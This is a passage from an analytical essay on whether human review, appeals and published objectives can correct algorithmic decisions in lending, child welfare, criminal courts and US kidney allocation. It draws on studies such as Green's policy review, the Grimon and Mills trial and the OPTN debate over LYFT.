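Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He found that the policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and concluded from the research that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies call for.

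People often defer to software when they shouldn't. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. People also wrongly override software. American judges frequently reject recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increases the number in jail, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

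Explanations and training, the usual remedies, are less helpful than they sound. Green cites studies in which explanations failed to help people make better use of an algorithm's predictions, and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces deference but doesn't eliminate it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. If that is typical, people are less likely to get a correction when the recommendation is badly wrong.

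Counting overrides doesn't show how well reviewers judge cases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports one laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study, judges followed a pretrial tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Neither figure shows whether the people who disagreed with the algorithm were right.

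An experiment by the European Commission's research centre comes closest to the loan example. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to lend to or hire.

The applicants were real people who had already done a task. Job applicants had added up numbers for five minutes. Loan applicants had received money that tripled in value and had chosen how much to send back to the lender. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had added up more numbers or returned more money.

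A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told those who had advice which kind of model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both models equally often, but not very often. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. However, the models were probably trained on data from the same applicants the professionals were judging, which would make the advice look better than it would be for new applicants.

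The models still influenced who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men. So human oversight didn't stop the generic model from introducing discrimination against women, even though the overseers knew about the risk and often ignored the model's advice. The fair model didn't remove bias by nationality either, because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

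In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employers, and that they put the company first where its interests conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system. A lender therefore can't assume that its reviewers will consider need just because nobody has forbidden it, and would have to tell them to do so.

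Human reviewers might still follow a system's objective when they are supposed to apply a different one. Green describes experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about defendants. Seeing a risk score led them to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without realising it. A reviewer who is supposed to judge a loan application by its purpose might likewise see a score of 0.76 at the top of the file and focus on whether the applicant will repay.

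Most of this research is about people who see a recommendation while making the original decision, so it may not apply fully to appeals. Someone handling an appeal has a specific complaint to investigate and may have new evidence. But Green is pessimistic about appeals too, because they put the burden on the affected person and still depend on a reviewer's ability to judge an algorithm's output.

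### When people improve on the system

Some people do correct algorithms. Green mentions an evaluation that found child welfare staff overrode many of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool's errors. *Man and machine* cites research from 2025 in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations.

The most detailed evidence comes from a randomised trial in an American child protection agency. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five social workers who decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate and had capacity for only about 30% of them. For a random selection of families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether each child would go into foster care within two years. The teams were free to ignore the score.

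The trial covered 4,681 children. Children whose teams could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, although the teams investigated about the same share of families. Investigators, who weren't told the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

The teams seem to have got these results by using the score as a summary of the family's past and concentrating on what it left out. Their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family's circumstances. The results did not come from investigating more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers were also asking which children an investigation would help, while the algorithm predicted only which children were at risk.

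When the teams worked without the tool, children with the highest score whom they chose not to investigate later came to much more harm than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations on an index of hospital visits. When the teams could see the score, the gap was only about 0.1. This suggests that teams who saw the score usually had good reasons for going against it, though the estimate is imprecise.

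The trial compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't. It couldn't include a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone, because the law sets its own criteria for investigating a family. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what the algorithm would have achieved alone, using assumptions that favoured it. The teams with the tool did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. So the trial is strong evidence that the tool helped workers, but weaker evidence that workers using it make better decisions than the algorithm would alone.

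These results are compatible with Green's pessimism. In the European experiment, the professionals had the same facts about each applicant as the models and had to predict the same thing. They had little to add except their own preferences. The social workers knew about the new allegation, which the algorithm was not given, and they could discuss it with colleagues. Grimon and Mills think it helped that the agency deliberately kept some information out of the algorithm, so the workers knew where their own expertise lay.

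This is an encouraging sign for appeals, because an appeal lets people provide information that the system lacks, but much less so for an operator that asks reviewers to look at the same file again. The trial didn't involve appeals, and the families usually didn't know that anyone was discussing them, so it can't show how well reviewers would respond to a complaint.

### Expert help in criminal courts

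Criminal courts in the United States meet several of the conditions for effective review better than most appeals processes. A defendant has a lawyer, the judge doesn't work for the prosecution, and the court can reject evidence. Even so, lawyers find evidence from software very hard to challenge.

For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in or with public defence, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer. They asked about software the government uses to help convict people, such as facial recognition and programs that analyse DNA mixed from several people.

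A DNA program estimates how much more likely the evidence would be if the defendant had contributed to the mixture than if a stranger had. Someone at the laboratory first has to enter the number of contributors, which may be a matter of judgment. A lawyer who doesn't know this may never think to ask about it.

Defenders therefore relied heavily on expert witnesses and specialist colleagues, who helped them decide which documents to request, find possible flaws and explain them in court. Huang and Grote want case workers to provide similar support. But the defenders struggled to find experts who were available and willing, and their offices had little money to hire them. Jin and Salehi cite a survey in which almost three-quarters of county public defender offices received more cases per lawyer than the recommended maximum, so many lawyers have little time to learn how a program works.

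The defenders also had to overcome the assumption among judges and jurors that the software was reliable. When a judge did allow them to examine a program rigorously, prosecutors and software companies sometimes withdrew the evidence. That may help the defendant, but the program remains untested and can still be used against other defendants.

With only 17 interviews, the study can't show how often any of this happens. It does show that even when experts help a lawyer ask the right questions, she may not get answers.

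People can sometimes win a challenge to an automated decision because they weren't told how it was made. Houston's school district used a statistical system to evaluate its teachers and ended some of their contracts as a result. According to Lyons and colleagues, the company behind the system kept its method secret. Twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court, without having to prove any score wrong, that the secrecy violated the teachers' right to due process because they couldn't meaningfully challenge the decisions.

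### Feeling fairly treated

Appeals can correct mistakes and give people a chance to have their say. TSPA's *User Appeals*, part of a curriculum for online content moderators, lists both purposes, but an operator can easily achieve one without the other. An applicant who was refused a loan may feel better after a sympathetic phone call from someone who had no power to change the decision. Another may get her loan after the lender corrects its record of her income, but still resent having had to ask.

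Appeals don't reliably make people feel better about a decision. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) report a large online experiment on social media platforms' decisions to remove content. They compared several forms of appeal with no appeal at all. None of the forms led people to see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or to feel more in control.

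People's written appeals may help explain this. Many argued that the decision itself was wrong, but some objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation, or inconsistency across the system. A reviewer who can only restore or remove one post cannot address those complaints. However, the experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show that appeals fail to correct mistakes.

It is also unclear whether people prefer a human to make these decisions. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on content moderation, describes one study in which users saw human moderation as fairer and less biased than automated moderation, and another in which they saw automated moderation as less biased and more transparent. So operators can't assume that putting a person in charge will increase trust. Greater trust also wouldn't be evidence of better decisions, because human overseers in other studies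 often made decisions worse.

Some practical failures in appeals processes affect both fairness and accuracy. Lyons and colleagues describe Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed a platform's decision. Many found no instructions on how to appeal, or never got a reply. Another 245 hadn't appealed, some because they didn't know how and others because they didn't expect an answer. A platform that ignores appeals loses people's trust and never finds out about the mistakes they would have reported.

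### Discretion and favouritism

A reviewer can consider an applicant's need, but he can also favour people he likes. In the European experiment, German professionals said they preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italians. *Man and machine* reports that in Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing, age, marital status, employment and race helped to predict when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice. Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. Even a reviewer with no such biases may be more generous than a colleague, so equally needy applicants could get different results.

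Green sees a contradiction in governments adopting algorithms to make decisions consistent, then adding human oversight to make them flexible. Because governments don't say how much consistency or flexibility they want, there is no clear way to tell whether a reviewer is doing well.

A public loan scheme could reduce the problem by publishing the criteria its reviewers apply and requiring them to give written reasons. Suppose its policy allows them to approve anyone who scores above 0.74 and can prove a serious need, for example with an eviction notice. An applicant with a score of 0.76 would know what to send. A reviewer who still refused her would have to explain why the notice wasn't enough, and an auditor could check whether he had accepted similar notices from other people.

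The scheme could also give the same file to several reviewers and change only the applicant's name or score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* proposes such a test for college admissions, to see whether changing the score changes the decision about the same person. This kind of test is useful because nobody has to know the correct decision, which people may disagree about when several values are at stake.

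Green lists written justification and supervisor approval for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. A reviewer who can uphold a refusal with one click, but needs a written justification and a supervisor's approval to reverse it, will probably uphold too many. Requiring reasons for both outcomes would remove that incentive, though each review would take longer.

Reviewers can also give dishonest reasons. One who dislikes an applicant can write that her evidence of eviction was weak. An auditor can test that claim by reading the eviction notice, but would find it much harder to test a claim that she "seemed unreliable". Written reasons therefore limit favouritism best when the criteria concern things applicants can document. However, such criteria would leave out people whose needs are real but hard to prove, much as a model does when it has no field for them.

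Removing discretion wouldn't guarantee fairness either. Grimon and Mills estimate that if the child protection agency had investigated the families with the highest scores, without letting reviewers make exceptions, it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than its workers did, with no sign that those children would have been safer.

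## Ways to challenge the objective itself

Suppose a loan reviewer agrees with the applicant who has a 0.76 probability of repaying, and thinks the lender should value serious need at $300. Making an exception only for her would be unfair to others in need, but the lender would lose money by lowering the threshold to 0.74 for all of them. If 1,000 such applicants a year fall between 0.74 and 0.80, with an average of 0.77, the lender would lose about $150 per loan, or $150,000 a year. Few lenders would let one reviewer make a decision that expensive while reviewing a single application.

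The applicant is also badly placed to argue for the change. She knows her own need but not how many people share it, how often they repay or what a default costs. She usually has no legal right to complain about what the operator maximises unless a public body made the decision. If the operator is distributing something scarce, moving her up the list moves other people down, and they have no chance to reply to her appeal.

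Someone who wants to challenge the objective needs to reach whoever sets the rule and present evidence about everyone it affects. One of the best documented large-scale attempts to do this concerned kidney transplants.

### A proposal to maximise years of life

In the United States, software matches kidneys from deceased donors to people on a national waiting list. Congress left the rules to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), whose members include transplant centres and the organisations that recover organs. *Negotiating Values* (Weimer, 2025) suggests that this helped legislators avoid blame from constituents who wanted more favourable rules.

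At the start of the 2000s, kidney allocation rules mostly favoured whoever had waited longest. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, explains that older people with few years to live sometimes got kidneys from young donors, while young people got kidneys from old donors and later needed another transplant. In 2000 the federal government required the rules to balance efficient use of organs with fair access, which led to a long review, according to *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system*.

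For several years the leading proposal was a score called life years from transplant, or LYFT. *Calculating Life Years from Transplant (LYFT)* (2008) defines it as a patient's expected median lifespan with a particular kidney minus her expected median lifespan on dialysis. A 30-year-old who can expect 25 more years with the kidney and 12 without it scores 13. A 65-year-old who can expect nine years with it and five without scores 4. Ranking by LYFT alone would give the kidney to the younger patient even if the older one had waited much longer.

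Robinson's *Voices in the Code* uses interviews and archives to tell the story of the proposal. In a talk for the research institute Data & Society, he described a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007 that hundreds of people attended, including surgeons, nurses, social workers, transplant recipients and living donors. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses the system but doesn't run it, had simulated who would gain and lose. The share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would have risen from 7% to 23%, and the share going to people in their fifties would have roughly halved, according to a panel discussion of the book (Hendrix, 2023).

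Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, was the first speaker with neither a medical degree nor a PhD. He had looked after himself for decades and was only now reaching kidney failure. LYFT would have given him a better chance of a transplant if his kidneys had failed earlier, so the score would in effect have penalized him for staying healthy. His complaint goes beyond Wang and colleagues' worry about incentives, because it would hold even if no patient changed their behaviour.

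Robinson said in the talk that OPTN abandoned the purely benefit-based approach after this meeting, but OPTN's own documents suggest that it did so more gradually. In a request for information, OPTN (2008) was still considering a score that combined LYFT with two other ideas. Representatives of patient groups and medical societies discussed the score at a second forum in January 2009. The committee then voted to look at alternatives, and SRTR's *Final Analyses for the OPTN Kidney Committee* (2010) examined six of them.

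The accounts also differ on why LYFT failed. Robinson emphasises unfairness to older patients, while OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) emphasises complexity. A patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next, and hospitals doubted they could keep everyone's medical tests up to date. Both objections probably mattered. Better administration might have dealt with the complexity, but not with the unfairness, which came from the objective.

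### What replaced LYFT

The committee then considered giving priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. It dropped the idea after legal experts advised that people might see it as age discrimination. It published its final proposal in September 2012, after more than 50 simulations, and invited comments for 12 weeks. New rules took effect on 4 December 2014, 11 years after OPTN's board ordered the review.

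Under these rules, most of the best fifth of kidneys go first to the fifth of adult patients expected to live longest after a transplant, though children and some other groups come ahead of them. Waiting time still largely determines who gets the other kidneys. It now starts when a patient begins dialysis, even if she joins the waiting list years later.

*Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (Friedewald, 2013), the committee chair's presentation to OPTN's board, gives the simulated effects of five versions. "Longevity matching" means giving the best kidneys to the patients with the longest expected survival.

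| Proposal | Years of life gained | Share of transplants to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (the final proposal) | 8,380 | 52% |

The final proposal gave up about two-thirds of LYFT's projected gain so that older people would get many more transplants. It still gave them little access to the best kidneys. According to Friedewald's figures, 97% of patients aged 18 to 25 would be in the fifth of patients given priority for those kidneys, compared with only 10% of those aged 46 to 55 and nobody older.

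Public comments changed some details. For example, the committee removed a fixed limit on antibody levels and let hospitals set their own. But it kept the survival score unchanged despite 16 comments, some of which questioned the score's accuracy and use of age. It also rejected eight objections to counting earlier time on dialysis, because excluding or capping that time would have disproportionately harmed minority patients.

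The survival score isn't very accurate. Given two recipients, it correctly picks the one who will live longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OPTN reported that using every available fact would raise this to only about 71%, and instead chose a score that uses four simple factors and that anyone can check. *Fixing a Mismatch* objects that the score treats two very different patients alike. One is a 27-year-old with diabetes who has spent eight years on dialysis and had two failed transplants. The other is a 64-year-old who needs a first transplant and hasn't started dialysis. OPTN's published formula does give them similar scores, assuming the older patient doesn't have diabetes.

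| Contribution to the score | 27-year-old | 64-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Age above 25 | 0.064 | 1.833 |
| Diabetes | 1.262 | 0 |
| Dialysis | 0.475 | 0.130 |
| Earlier transplant | 0.161 | 0 |
| Total | 1.962 | 1.963 |

Equal totals don't prove the formula wrong, because the two patients might have similar life expectancies after a transplant. But the younger patient arguably loses more by not getting the kidney, and the score doesn't measure that loss. LYFT was meant to come closer to measuring it, by subtracting each patient's expected life without the kidney from their expected life with it.

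The results since 2014 are mixed. Robinson reports that the racial gap in the chance of getting a transplant narrowed greatly, and *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* says short-term studies found higher transplant rates for Black patients and other minorities. Deaths on the waiting list fell among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, according to *Waiting-List and early posttransplant prognosis among ethnoracial groups*. But the number of white and Black recipients who died or whose new kidney never worked began to rise again, which could be partly because more people had transplants. *Burden of excess mortality* suggests that middle-aged recipients may have had a disproportionate share of extra deaths under the new system.

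These mostly compare the years before and after the change, when other things in medicine were changing too. The evidence that the new rules improved access for minority patients is fairly good, because counting time from the start of dialysis should have had that effect. The gain of 8,380 years of life was only a projection.

OPTN also had advantages that most operators lack. Its bylaws reserve at least a quarter of its board's seats for patients, donors and their families, and SRTR could show them what each proposal would do. Even so, Robinson thinks the transplant community did little to help people overcome obstacles to taking part, such as a lack of time or childcare. A commercial lender has no such board and no duty to hold public meetings, so its applicants would first have to persuade a regulator or legislature to require either.

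### Weighing several objectives

No version in Friedewald's table is best on both measures. One way to choose is to combine the measures in a weighted sum:

score = years of life gained + w × percentage of transplants to people over 50.

The weight w is the number of years of life that one percentage point is worth. Raising it from 500 to 1,000 reverses the ranking of LYFT and the final proposal.

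| | Score if w = 500 | Score if w = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT | 40,294 | 54,794 |
| Final proposal | 34,380 | 60,380 |

The final proposal gives up 17,414 years of life for 23 percentage points, so the ranking changes at about 757 years per point. Two people could agree on every number in the simulations, yet one could prefer LYFT and the other the final proposal because they disagree about w.

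Another way to challenge an objective is to set a hard constraint. If at least 45% of transplants had to go to people over 50, the version that saved the most years of life would be age matching combined with longevity matching, which would give that group 46%. If the minimum were 50%, the final proposal would be chosen instead. The ban on age discrimination was also a constraint, because it ruled out both forms of age matching regardless of how many years of life they saved.

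Laufer and colleagues warn that constraints can be a weak way to protect a value. Exceeding the required minimum doesn't improve a policy's score, so the best policy for the main objective often only just meets it. They compare two ways to run a city's transport. A private company might maximise profit while providing the level of access to poor neighbourhoods that its contract requires. A public agency might maximise access within a budget. Both consider access and money, but the company has no reason to provide more access than it promised.

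An operator can also publish the trade-offs without choosing a weight in advance, by listing every policy that no other policy beats on all the measures. In Friedewald's table, this rules out age matching alone, because combining it with longevity matching produces more years of life and more transplants for older people. Choosing among the remaining four requires a judgement about what to give up. This seems the best of the three methods for a public argument, because people can compare results they care about instead of guessing a number like 757.

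All three methods include values that a single objective leaves out. OPTN's proposal, for example, gives a patient one point for each year of waiting and extra points if her immune system would reject most donors' kidneys. A patient incompatible with 90% to 95% of donors gets 6.71 extra points, so she would rank ahead of an easily matched but otherwise identical patient in the same priority group who had waited six years longer. Before the change, the hardest patients to match received 0.09 compatible offers a year, compared with about 17 for the easiest, so the extra points address a serious problem. People can still argue that 6.71 is too high or too low.

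But *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns about unwieldy, little-debated targets, and that warning applies here. Combining two measures takes one judgement about their relative value, and combining ten takes nine. Some measures also overlap, so an operator may count the same thing twice. People at the public forums complained that LYFT alone had too many variables, and it was meant to be only one part of the final score.

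OPTN has since worked on a more ambitious composite, a points system that would consider all of a patient's characteristics together, along with several facts about the donor (OPTN, 2024). To choose the weights, the committee set goals for each characteristic and used an analysis by MIT to see how changing priorities would alter the results (OPTN, 2025). It then sent several possible policies to SRTR for simulation. This process partly addresses the textbook's warning, but it needs specialists, and most operators don't have an independent body to test their proposals. A lender that added ten weights to its formula without this kind of help would probably make the formula harder to challenge.

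### Who should have to justify the system

OPTN consulted people before it changed the rules. Operators more often start using a system and leave its critics to prove that something is wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that the burden of proof should be on the operator, because they found the same seven shortcomings in every system they studied. They would presume predictive optimisation illegitimate until the operator shows otherwise, and would not allow an operator to go ahead without satisfactory answers.

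They provide 27 questions for operators and critics, with between two and five on each shortcoming. A lender might face questions along these lines:

1. Would a smaller loan or a guarantee work better than a refusal?
2. Does falling three months behind really mean that a borrower won't repay?
3. How do new applicants differ from the past borrowers in the training data?
4. How much more accurate is the model than a simple rule?
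5. Which groups does it judge less accurately, and what will the lender do about it besides adjusting the model?
6. How can a refused applicant find and correct a mistake, and what will that cost?
7. What will happen when applicants learn how to raise their scores?

Wang and colleagues would place a heavier burden on governments, on operators whose decisions people can't avoid, and on systems that can do serious harm. The burden would be much lighter for a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them advertisements.

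One objection is that existing human procedures would fail the same test. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as inconsistent, costly and biased, and accept that officials often write rules with vague goals and never test whether the rules work. For example, Friedewald told OPTN's board that the old kidney rules' heavy reliance on waiting time achieved nothing except giving transplants to those who had waited longest. If only the new proposals had to be justified, the old rules would have stayed in place by default.

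Wang and colleagues reply that officials could test their rules but usually don't, and that simple formulas people can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do other serious harm. This concedes a lot, because an operator would then have to show only that its system is better than the alternatives, including the human procedure it replaces.

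A comparative test seems fairer than a presumption against one kind of system, but the test also needs to allow trials. Grimon and Mills couldn't have studied the child protection tool in a randomised trial if the agency had needed proof of benefit first. The operator should still have to provide the evidence, since it has the data and decides whether to run a trial.

Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries as an alternative to human judgement or a better model. In a partial lottery, everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance of being selected. If a hospital admitted patients to its care programme this way, with illness as the standard, the patient with expected costs of $5,000 would have the same chance as the equally ill patient with expected costs of $8,000. A lottery wouldn't suit decisions such as bail, where treating similar people differently is harder to defend.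 Operators could also go back to written categories, or try to reduce the scarcity that makes them rank people.

Shifting the burden of proof has a further limit, because Wang and colleagues mostly test systems against goals their developers already claim, such as accuracy, fairness and efficiency. In the simulations, LYFT was very good at its stated goal of increasing years of life. Grawe objected to pursuing that goal at the expense of older patients, so more evidence of LYFT's success wouldn't have addressed his objection.

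### What a published objective should contain

People can't demand a justification for an objective they have never seen. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to document what their systems optimise, but this documentation is for regulators, not the public. Laufer and colleagues call for documentation of optimisation and describe the choices builders make at each stage. Their account suggests what a lender should publish, although they don't provide a form to fill in.

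| Choice | What the lender would say |
|---|---|
| Objective | It maximises expected profit and gives no value to meeting a need |
| Target | It counts a loan as repaid if the borrower never fell more than three months behind |
| Options | It can only approve or refuse, and doesn't consider guarantors |
| Constraints | Any minimum share of loans for people in need, and whether this changes any decisions |
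| Measurement | How it arrived at a loss of $4,000 per default, and how wrong that figure could be |
| Calculation | Any shortcuts, and how far they could leave it from the best result |
| Use | How it will check for effects that build up over time |

The row about options is easy to overlook. An applicant whose brother would guarantee her loan could read a full description of the profit calculation and still not realise that the lender had never considered guarantees. The lender's calculation is too simple to need shortcuts, but an agency that matches thousands of families to flats might use a method that is only certain to achieve 90% of the best possible result. A family that missed out would have reason to ask whether a better result would have given them a flat.

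Effects that build up over time matter in lending because lenders learn only from the loans they make. If a lender wrongly refuses everyone in some group, it will never collect the repayments that would prove it wrong. Laufer and colleagues describe a similar problem in predictive policing, where software sends officers to places with many recorded crimes, and the officers then record more crimes there.

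The statement should also list what the builders considered but left out, and why. Laufer and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a formula whether someone omitted a value carelessly or on purpose. If the lender writes that it left out applicants' need because it had no way to measure it, a critic could propose eviction notices as evidence. If the lender writes that it left out need because it wants to maximise profit, the critic knows that better data won't help and that she has to argue about the goal.

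A lender should publish the statement of its objective before it uses the system, and record the date and reason for each change. Laufer and colleagues note that someone can make almost any decision look optimal by choosing the objective and the available options afterwards. A lender that first stated its objective in response to a complaint could do this.

Even a complete statement may not lead to much debate. Robinson once thought that publishing data would be enough to get people involved, but the kidney debate changed his mind. That debate worked as well as it did because people produced plain summaries, charts and annual reports. The most useful addition to the lender's statement would be a forecast of who gains and who loses, like the chart that showed people in their fifties losing about half their transplants.

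### Lawsuits and audits

The kidney debate was thorough but almost ignored geography. The rules offered organs first within local zones, yet Robinson found that people hardly mentioned the zones in thousands of pages of documents. A patient's zone affected her chance of getting a kidney more than any other factor that shouldn't have mattered. Median waits in some groups of states were more than twice as long as in others.

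In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a patient in New York City who needed a lung, argued in a lawsuit that the zones were arbitrary, because a lung from a nearby donor in New Jersey could go to someone farther away who lived in the donor's zone. According to Robinson, the courts forced OPTN within days to replace the zones with circles around donor hospitals. OPTN's board later removed the zones from the kidney rules too (OPTN 2020).

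Holman succeeded where most individual appeals would fail because she challenged the rule itself, and because OPTN had to follow federal requirements that it hadn't written. Her case also shows that going to court can rush a change. OPTN spent more than a decade debating smaller changes with patients and doctors, but made this one in less than a week, which left little time to find out who would lose from it.

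Even when an operator is free to choose its objective, a group may find evidence that no individual could. Suppose the lender refused 200 people to whom it gave a 76% chance of repaying, and all of them borrow elsewhere. If 170 of them (85%) repay, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The lender could reply that other lenders had picked the best of the people it refused, but it would still have a serious discrepancy to explain. Groups can also share the cost of lawyers and experts. In the nH Predict case, the patients suing UnitedHealth obtained an order for documents about the software's goals, and such an order would be very expensive to pursue over one denial.

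A group could show that a lender's estimates were too low without showing that the lender should give weight to applicants' need. To challenge the lender's objective, the group would need a legal standard, such as discrimination law, or enough public support to change the law.

Lawsuits and criticism have more often stopped systems, such as Australia's robo-debt, than improved their objectives. According to Wang and colleagues, Oregon withdrew a child welfare tool it was building after critics published evidence of racial bias in a similar tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Withdrawing a tool can prevent a lot of harm, but officials still have to decide which families to investigate, and the basis for their decisions may be harder to see.

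Obermeyer and colleagues came closer to replacing an objective when their audit of the health algorithm led the manufacturer to test a new target. The manufacturer did so voluntarily, after the researchers, who had obtained unusually complete records, showed it both the fault and a workable alternative. A better target would help only future patients, not those already passed over under the old one.
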